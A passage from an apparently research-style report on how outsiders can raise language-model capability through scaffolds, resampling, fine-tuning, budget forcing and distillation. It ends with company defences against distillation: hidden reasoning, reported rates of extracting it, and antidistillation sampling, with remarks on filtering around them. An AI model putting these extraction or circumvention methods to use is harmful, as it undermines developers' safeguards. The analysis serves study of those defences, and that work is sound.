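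The same scaffold can also lengthen a model's reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems whose parts depend on one another, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of problems alone and 50.6% with the scaffold. Its success rate rose from 37% to 93% on chess, but fell from 26% to 6% on mathematics and from 40% to 11% on computer science. When the prompt explained how to break the problems down, the scaffold did better than the model alone in every subject and solved 65.6% overall. Some of this improvement may come from ordinary Python code, which can do parts of the logic and chess problems. But the added instructions changed only how the model divided the work, and with them the scaffold helped in mathematics and computer science instead of hurting.

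Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a phrase hidden in a long text, and the other was to classify and count entries.

| Model and task | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
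| DeepSeek v3.2, counting entries | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, counting entries | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

In three of the four rows, the scaffold made results worse, and a second level of recursion never helped. The scaffold also slowed the model down. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find the phrase without the scaffold, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one run at depth 2, it was asked for the "magic numbers" in the passage and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of using the text.

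The apparent exception, DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42%, is weak evidence that the scaffold helped the model find answers. According to Wang's notes, it had found answers without the scaffold but put them in long explanations when the benchmark required a fixed format. The other differences are also uncertain, because each figure comes from one run of 20 questions. Kimi's drop from 60% to 55% is a difference of one question, though DeepSeek's drop from 100% to 70% is a difference of six.

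Both models could read these texts without a scaffold, so Wang's results are weak evidence about inputs that exceed the context window. But they show that a scaffold can interfere with a model that doesn't need it. An outsider who wants to lift a limit has to match the scaffold to the model and the task, and can find the right depth only by testing different depths.

### How a weak verifier limits resampling

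The simplest wrapper runs the model on the same problem repeatedly until an answer passes a test. If the test never passes a wrong answer, as with a program that checks mathematical proofs, any model with some chance of success will eventually solve the problem, provided the outsider can pay for enough attempts. Most tests pass some wrong answers, however, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits what repeated sampling can achieve, whatever the budget.

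Take a model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a verifier that passes every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are right and pass. Of the 800 wrong ones, 80 pass as well. An answer that passes is therefore right in 200 of 280 cases, or about 71%. Ten thousand attempts would give ten times as many answers of both kinds and leave the percentage where it was. In general, with accuracy p on a single try and a rate f at which the verifier passes wrong answers, the ceiling is

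p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

The scaffold gets close to this ceiling quickly. In the example, 28% of attempts pass, so the first passing answer takes three or four tries on average, and ten tries produce at least one in 96% of cases. With the same verifier, a weaker model that solves the problem in 5% of attempts has a lower ceiling of 34%. A verifier that passes only 1% of wrong answers raises the ceiling to 96% for the first model and 84% for the weaker one.

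A stronger model that gets 75% right on the first try would thus beat the model with 20% accuracy paired with the weaker of these verifiers, no matter how many attempts the weaker model made. Stroebl and colleagues looked for this effect in two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide whether a program was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned fractions into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

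Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited sampling, several of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. But a lower p would produce the same pattern by itself, even if the tests caught the same share of every model's mistakes.

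The ceiling applies to scaffolds that accept any answer that passes. Combining the verifier with a vote can do better when answers are easy to compare. Among the answers that pass in the first example, right ones outnumber wrong ones by 2.5 to 1, so by the voting formula a lead of 3 votes would raise the accuracy from 71% to 94%. This assumes that the model has a 20% chance of solving this particular problem. If 20% is an average over problems it always solves and problems it never solves, voting doesn't help with the second kind. For open-ended work, such as long programs, two correct answers may also look different, which makes votes hard to count.

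Wrong answers can also do harm, which is a reason to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for an incorrect one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even when the attempts were counted as free. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so the programs that passed later came increasingly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

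How much this matters to an outsider depends on the damage a mistake would do. If they can try a wrong answer, see it fail and carry on, they have in effect a second and better verifier. They have only their original test if the first mistake would do lasting damage.

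## Experiments with language models: fine-tuning for longer reasoning

Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model itself, and can turn a model that answers briefly into one that reasons at length. In one well-known experiment, the training took 26 minutes. How much an outsider can gain this way depends on whether the training creates new ability or brings out ability the model already had. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability more reliable, while training on a stronger model's reasoning can add new ability.

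### Two ways to train longer reasoning

In supervised fine-tuning for longer reasoning, each example contains a question, a long chain of thought and an answer. The model learns to write phrases that introduce a check or a new approach, and to write more before the marker that ends its reasoning. The examples usually come from another model that already reasons at length, so this is usually a form of distillation.

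Reinforcement learning needs only questions whose answers a program can check. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version. The model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

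(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Attempts can get longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length. For example, if attempts that include a check are right more often, training makes checking more common. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised examples. Its answers became longer and more accurate as training went on.

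### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model reason at length. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They collected 59,029 questions, many of them in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. After removing badly formatted entries and questions that Qwen2.5 could already answer, they chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains. Fine-tuning the model on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours.

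They tested the model on AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 American competition for high-school students), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions). The scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| After fine-tuning, with forced continuation | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

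The last row uses what Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing. When the model is about to write the marker that ends its reasoning, the surrounding software blocks the marker and inserts the word "Wait", so the model has to continue. In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. The software can also insert the marker early to cut the reasoning short.

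On AIME24, fine-tuning improved the model's results much more than forced continuation did. The model solved 8 problems before fine-tuning, 15 after it, and 17 when "Wait" was also added to make it continue reasoning. The gain from forced continuation levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

Only 53.6% of the example solutions were correct, so they probably taught the model a way of working more than particular solutions. The choice of examples also seemed to matter. A model trained on 1,000 random examples from the same collection scored 36.7% on AIME24. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 53.3% but took 394 processor-hours. These comparisons are rough because AIME24 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

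Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model's original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that the thousand examples merely activated an existing ability.

### Forcing a model to continue

With budget forcing, accuracy rose with the number of tokens. Wu found that most of this rise occurred because low token limits cut answers short. If a model needs 4,000 tokens to solve a problem and the software stops it at 1,000, it has to answer prematurely. Raising the limit then improves accuracy, but only up to the level the model would have reached by itself. Models not trained on long chains of thought showed the same pattern.

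Adding "Wait" twice did much less, raising Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 15.6% to 18.9% on AIME24. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 77.8% and gave the same answer as before about 98% of the time. Some answers also switched back and forth, so a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when to stop. For example, when asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model went from the wrong answer to the right one and back.

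In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) repeated the test on three smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They sampled each AIME problem 64 times, which makes small differences easier to detect. They also tried replacing "Wait" with a new token, whose internal representation they trained by reinforcement learning while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows accuracy with up to three forced continuations.

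| Model and benchmark | No forcing | "Wait" | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME24 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME24 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama 8B, AIME24 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 93.8 |

The standard errors on AIME24 are 0.7 to 0.9 points, so forcing had little or no effect on the two Qwen models there. It helped more on GSM8K's easier school problems. For Llama, the trained token more than doubled the gain from "Wait" on both benchmarks. A better cue therefore improved a model without changing its weights, although training the cue took about five days on eight GPUs.

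Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning was an improvement in formatting. For the smallest model on GSM8K, the trained token added 15 points when the grading program accepted only answers in the required format. When a language model judged the answers that the program couldn't read, the gain shrank to 6 points.

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, a 2026 study of overthinking, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% of the time when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Harder problems tend to produce longer reasoning, which could explain part of this decline, but accuracy fell almost as much when the software forced the extra length. On MATH500, the best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

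### Steering a model that hasn't learned to reason at length

If fine-tuning only releases an ability, it should be possible to produce much of the same performance without changing the original model's weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, meaning the model before its reasoning training, and the reasoning model made from it. The method has three steps:

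1. Sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, using patterns in its internal activity.
2. For each kind, find a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model more likely to take such a step when software adds it to the model's internal values.
3. Let the base model write the answer. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, identify the kind of step it is taking and add the matching vector to the base model.

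Steering is judged by how much of the gap between the two models' scores it closes. On GSM8K, for example, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B from 69.5% to 95.5%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 97.2%, so steering recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 points, or 94%.

Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average. The software steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, average recovery was only 11%. Three reasoning models made from the same 32-billion-parameter base show the difference on MATH500:

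| Reasoning training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, while distillation changes the steps themselves. Control tests support the first claim. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while choosing the kind of step at random recovered 20 to 28%. Random vectors made the base model worse.

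But the finished reasoning model has to run alongside the base model and determine when and how strongly to steer it, so an outsider without the reasoning model couldn't use this method. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but not that it can organize them alone. The answers also had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models might partly reflect a failure to find good vectors.

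### Rare successes before training

Another way to look for hidden ability is to let the base model try many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts per problem rose to tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem (pass@128).

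*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how pass@k curves can cross. One model always solves problem A and never solves problem B, while another solves each problem in 10% of attempts. The first model's pass@k is 50% for any number of attempts. The second model's starts at 10%, passes 50% at the seventh attempt and approaches 100%. Training that turns the second model into the first improves single-attempt accuracy but leaves the model unable to solve problem B.

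Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k, but they can't explain the whole effect. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among the hardest AIME24 problems that the base model solved, five of the six clear cases had at least one valid chain of thought. The programming results showed the same crossing, even though a lucky guess there would have to pass every test.

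Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. On the two AIME problems they examined, these solutions closely resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. A distilled model, however, clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested don't give a model abilities that its base model lacks, while distillation can.

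Even if reinforcement learning only brings out ability a model already has, it can make a large practical difference. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 10% of the time will almost never complete the task, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about 12% of the time. Training can also make correct answers common enough to be useful when there is no good verifier to pick out rare ones.

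Fine-tuning can also make repeated sampling less effective. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer mathematics problems without a chain of thought and tested it after each pass through the training data.

| Passes through the data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
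| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model became more confident in its first choice, which was usually wrong, and so tried fewer alternatives. Many of the successes in the last column are probably guesses, since the model wrote no reasoning. Training the model directly to succeed within many attempts reduced this overconfidence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning can make a model stop solving problems it previously solved only occasionally, which are the problems where repeated attempts and a verifier help most. An outsider who plans to combine fine-tuning with search may therefore get less from search if they train for too long.

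### Moving the boundary

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its overall pass@256 falls, because the total shows only the net effect of gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during ordinary reinforcement learning. Some problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, problems it could no longer solve increasingly offset these gains.

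Cai and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with problems beyond the model's reach. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give the model nothing to learn from. They tried to get around this with three rounds of training. In each round, they:

1. sampled each training problem up to 256 times to measure its difficulty for the current model;
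2. chose 10 problems that the model solved only after many attempts and 10 that it hadn't solved at all, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them;
3. used reinforcement learning on a range of problems that included enough solvable ones to produce useful rewards.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this retraining raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed to solve it. The retrained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the base models had solved.

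The result contradicts the general claim that training that includes reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can do. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can do this, because a teacher supplied some of the solutions.

Some of the baselines also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, scored 0% on AIME24 and 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt. Ringel and colleagues measured 46% and 89% for an older distilled model with 7 billion parameters. A token limit or problems with the answer format may have lowered the newer model's scores, in which case learning to finish its answers would look like new reasoning ability. Without this model and Qwen3-8B, which scored similarly low, the other three still gained about 8.7 points on average.

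The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. In experiments with artificial reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning helped models handle unfamiliar problems if earlier supervised training had taught them the separate skills involved, but not if that training had used complete solutions. In this view, reinforcement learning can give a model an ability it never showed before by combining skills in new ways, but only if the model already has those skills.

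### Why some base models respond better

The same training can help one model much more than another. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 49.8% to 66.4% with one attempt per problem. The score of a Llama model of similar size rose only from 9.2% to 12.4%.

Hu and colleagues describe a 2025 explanation by Gandhi and colleagues, who identified four habits of effective reasoning: checking results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. With identical reinforcement learning, base models that already showed these habits improved much more than models without them, and made good use of longer answers.

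This fits how the training works, because rewards can't make checking more common if none of the model's attempts includes a check. Training first on a few supervised examples of checking might produce some checks for reinforcement learning to reward, much as teacher solutions did for Cai and colleagues. So a failed attempt to lengthen one model's reasoning is weak evidence about another model, or about the same model trained on better examples.

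### Search around a model without reasoning training

An outsider could also leave the model unchanged and use more compute for search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared these options in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), using general-purpose models and models already trained to reason. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem from the general-purpose models and chose among them by majority vote. They also tried having a model score the answers, revise them repeatedly or combine several of them.

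Drawing more samples eventually stopped improving the general-purpose models' accuracy. Even with 256 samples, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was less accurate than a Llama model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1, though the distilled model used far less compute per problem. When Wang and colleagues cut the distilled models' reasoning short, accuracy fell to about the level of the general-purpose models. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote among 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was less accurate than their fine-tuned version of that model.

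The plateau is compatible with the finding that base models catch up on pass@k. If 5 of 256 answers are right and 40 give the same wrong number, the problem counts as solved at pass@256, but a majority vote gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues did not use a specially trained verifier and acknowledge that one might narrow the gap.

The comparison shows that retraining can beat a great deal of search when there is no good verifier. It doesn't show how much of the distilled models' advantage came from ability the original model already had, because they had also learned from a stronger teacher. Retraining and search can be combined, and the best combination was simple. For two of the distilled models, a majority vote did better than almost every more elaborate method.

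### Short reasoning as a trained habit

The s1 experiment suggests that a habit of answering briefly is a weak limit if an outsider can fine-tune the model. But training can also shorten reasoning in a way that is harder to reverse.

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of token limits in reinforcement learning. To save compute, developers often stop each training attempt at a fixed length, and an attempt that hasn't reached an answer by then gets no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small open-weight models this way. The table shows AIME accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B before and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

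| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The trained model did much better than the original at the budget used in training but gained nothing from budgets above 16,000 tokens, so a runtime cap had become a built-in limit. When allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the original model averaged about 27,000 and the trained models about 6,000. In all 18 training runs on this mathematics data, the original model overtook the trained one at large budgets.

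Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried to undo the limit by adding "Wait" up to four times to the reasoning of a version trained with a 4,000-token limit. With 64,000 tokens available, accuracy didn't change on AIME and rose by 3 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on a programming benchmark. They conclude that the training had compressed the reasoning itself, rather than just teaching the model to stop early. However, the forced continuations added fewer than 3,000 tokens, far short of the original model's usual length. Retraining on long solutions would be a more thorough way to try to undo the limit.

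The penalty for unfinished attempts seems to matter more than the shortness of the answers. Training on easy problems, where the model rarely hit the limit, preserved most of its performance at large budgets. Supervised training on artificially shortened solutions produced the same limit as reinforcement learning, but training on naturally short ones didn't. An outsider who has the original open-weight model can start from that instead. Someone with only the trained version must find a way to restore the longer reasoning, and the same is true when developers train a limit into a model on purpose.

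### Limits set by size or missing knowledge

Longer reasoning doesn't remove every limit. The models that Venhoff and colleagues studied include four from the Qwen2.5 family, trained by reinforcement learning in the same open project. Their MATH500 scores show how the results varied with size:

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 58.6% |
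| 7 billion | 63.9% | 87.6% |
| 32 billion | 61.1% | 95.8% |

The two largest models scored about the same before fine-tuning, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored 8 points higher than the other afterward. A model's score before fine-tuning can therefore be a poor predictor of its score after. The smallest model gained only 9 points, which suggests that its size limited how much this training could improve it.

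A small model can score higher with a different method, so one training run doesn't show the limit of what it can do. In the same tests, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, built on a base specialized in mathematics, scored 93.4%. Size still limits what a model can do, and the difference between sizes was large on harder problems. Ringel and colleagues measured 24% on AIME24 for a distilled model of that size and 46% for one with 7 billion parameters.

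In practice, reasoning training doesn't seem to make each pass through the network much deeper. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models use about as much of their depth as their base models do, so their improvement comes from writing more tokens. Reasoning training would help much less on a task that has to be done in one pass.

Missing knowledge is a different obstacle. A model can work out the consequences of facts it has learned, but more reasoning can't reliably supply a fact that it never encountered and can't derive. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which longer reasoning didn't reliably improve factual accuracy, and in Kurtulush's tests, described earlier, a chain of thought added less than 5 points on mostly factual questions. An outsider would have to supply the missing information through documents, tools or further training, and would need a source that contains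 it.

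## Distillation of language models: experiments and company reports

There is little evidence on how well a language model can learn from the results of search or many calls and then work without the extra software. Experiments show large gains when outsiders train their own model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies have reported that rivals collected millions of answers, but their reports don't show how much the rivals' models improved.

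### Learning from search

Search uses extra computation for every answer, whereas distillation uses it once, to generate the training examples. Suppose an outsider uses a scaffold that makes 100 model calls per answer to write 10,000 training examples, which takes a million calls. A student model that matched the scaffold in a single call would save 99 calls per answer. Ignoring the computation used in training, the savings would offset the initial million calls after about 10,100 answers.

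Expert iteration works this way in board games, where exact rules supply the positions and the results. Molfetta and Kwan's group went back to games to get similar data for language models. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a search that belongs to separate game-playing networks, not to the language model. They prepared the training data in four steps:

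1. For each of four simple board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, they trained a network by self-play to guide a tree search.
2. The search ran 50 simulations per position and recorded the move it chose, along with alternatives and possible replies.
3. Software replayed these moves under the rules of the game, discarded any record it couldn't reproduce, and described the rest in words.
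4. They combined about 15,600 examples from the four games. A fifth of these were questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

They trained language models on this material in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the written account of each search. The second was on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which has the account in its input, computes probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. The trained model gets no help from the search at test time.

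As a control, Molfetta and colleagues also repeated the self-distillation with examples from a simple program that picks moves by fixed rules, without search. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the win rate in 15 games that the training didn't include. Qwen3-8B appears twice because it can answer with or without a chain of thought.

| Model and test | Before | Supervised, search | Self-distilled, fixed rules | Self-distilled, search |
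|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, games | 15 | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B without a chain, mathematics | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B without a chain, games | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B with a chain, mathematics | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with a chain, games | 53.7 | 16.4 | 55.8 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
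| Llama-3.1-8B, games | 45 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

Training on board games raised the smallest model's mathematics score by 12.5 points. The control, which used fixed rules instead of search, raised it by 9.8 points, leaving only 2.7 for the search. Even that difference is uncertain, because the choice of training settings could matter more than the change from fixed rules to search. When Molfetta and colleagues tried other settings on the same model and data, the mathematics average ranged from 31.5 to 36.6, apart from one run that collapsed to 4.0.

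The search seems to have helped more with the games, where it raised the smallest model's win rate by 10 percentage points. That may be a difference of only two games, because in three of the four rows on games, every win rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each model had played 20 games.

Only two of the models, Qwen3-8B with a chain of thought and Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing in mathematics. The Qwen model already reasoned at length, so it had less room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B had plenty of room, and its original training may explain why it didn't improve. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues described earlier, reinforcement learning also helped a Qwen model much more than a Llama model.

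Supervised fine-tuning also made Qwen3-8B with a chain of thought worse at the new games, where its rate of legal moves fell from 100% of attempts to 31%. More varied examples helped the smallest model. When Molfetta and colleagues trained it on 50 sets of rules, made by altering five basic games, its average mathematics score rose to 39.2 with the same number of training steps.

The researchers also found that their trained model won most often when it chose moves that a new search rated highly. This is some evidence that the model learned how the search rates moves, but strong moves tend to win however a model learned them.

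This experiment doesn't test whether a language model can absorb the results of its own search. Molfetta and colleagues cite earlier projects that come closer to testing this, including ASTRO (2025), which trains a model on tree searches written out in ordinary language, and *Beyond Human Data* (2024), which trains a model on its own solutions after a filter has removed the wrong ones. The board-game model of Schultz and colleagues showed that a model that learns to write out a search can work without the outer loop but must still generate the extra tokens.

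### The students of DeepSeek-R1

An outsider with a stronger teacher can gain far more. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller students, which were existing open-weight Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The table gives the scores of two of the students, in percent.

| Student | AIME24 before | AIME24 after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
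|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.3 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 26.7 | 72.6 | 84.0 | 94.3 |

DeepSeek reported the scores after distillation itself. The scores before distillation come from Molfetta and colleagues for Llama and from Muennighoff and colleagues for Qwen. Both groups tested versions trained to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek started from the versions before that training, so the comparison is approximate. Test conditions also affect the scores. Ringel and colleagues measured only 36% on AIME24 for the same Llama student, though this is still about eight times its score before distillation.

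In its paper on R1, DeepSeek also reports training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples. That model scored 47.0% on AIME24, while the version trained on R1's examples scored 72.6%. The examples therefore gave the model something that this amount of reinforcement learning did not, which fits the evidence in the previous section that distillation can add new ability.

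No student matched the teacher, R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME24 and 97.3% on MATH500. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME24. After training on R1's reasoning, the students no longer tended to answer briefly, but each one's size still limited its performance.

DeepSeek used only supervised training for these student models. It reported that reinforcement learning afterwards brought significant further gains, but it left those results out of the paper. The published scores therefore understate what someone could achieve with the same examples and more training.

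### Hiding the reasoning

DeepSeek published R1's weights and allowed others to train on its outputs. Companies that keep their weights private set the price of each token and the maximum length of an answer, and they can show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. These controls don't apply to a student model once an outsider has enough examples to train it. The outsider can run the student for as long as they like and read everything it writes.

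Distillation also lets an outsider choose which abilities to copy. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher model and how often. A developer who wants a good programming model doesn't have to copy the teacher's other abilities.

A summary is less useful than the full reasoning for teaching a student model to reason at length, because it leaves out most of the steps. OpenAI tested this difference on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, after supervised fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning, students that learned from the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from high-level summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents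 the protection of exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety.

This is better evidence than a before-and-after score because it compares two groups of students. But O'Shei gives only the direction of the difference, not its size. A small gap would mean that summaries are nearly as useful to a distiller as the full text, while a large one would mean that hiding the reasoning keeps much of the teacher's ability from being copied. The result also doesn't show how either group would compare with students that never saw OpenAI's outputs.

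OpenAI reports that its models' hidden reasoning has become much harder to extract. In one internal test, according to O'Shei, attempts to obtain protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At these rates, collecting 100,000 examples of reasoning would take about 185,000 attempts with the older model and 50 million with the newer one. Distillers need many examples, so a defence can be useful even if it sometimes fails. However, an internal test can only include attacks that the testers thought of, and real distillers may find others.

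O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning hurts honest customers, who pay for these tokens and need to read them because the chain of thought often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Customers who see only a summary may notice the problem later.

### Poisoned examples and later training

A company could instead let customers read the reasoning but make it less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that changes how the teacher model chooses its tokens, so that student models learn less from its text while the teacher's accuracy stays the same. The method worked on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K.

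In a talk on the method, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, the speaker gives an example in which the teacher model answers 80% of problems correctly. Student models trained on its ordinary text reached 62%, and those trained on the altered text reached about 45%. Most of the altered reasoning looks normal, but computer code appears in the middle of a school problem about money. The speaker expects that people could get around the defence by filtering the text.

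A drop of 17 points is hard to interpret without the student's score before distillation. The defence would have removed about half of the student's potential gain if the student had started at 30%, and all of it if the student had started at 45%.

These scores also describe the student right after distillation, when an outsider may not have finished training it. The next step could be reinforcement learning, in which the student learns only from questions where some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If all questions were equally hard, a student making eight attempts at each would get such mixed results on about 99% of them with 45% accuracy, and on about 98% with 62% accuracy. The student trained on the poisoned examples would therefore have just as much to learn from, and might catch up.

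A student trained on summaries might also fail to catch up. In OpenAI's comparison, such students were still behind after some reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could have closed the gap, or the exact reasoning may have taught the other students steps that practice alone would rarely produce. To find out how well its defence works, a company has to give the student the same further training that a determined outsider would. Otherwise it may only learn that the defence delays the student.

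### The campaigns of 2026

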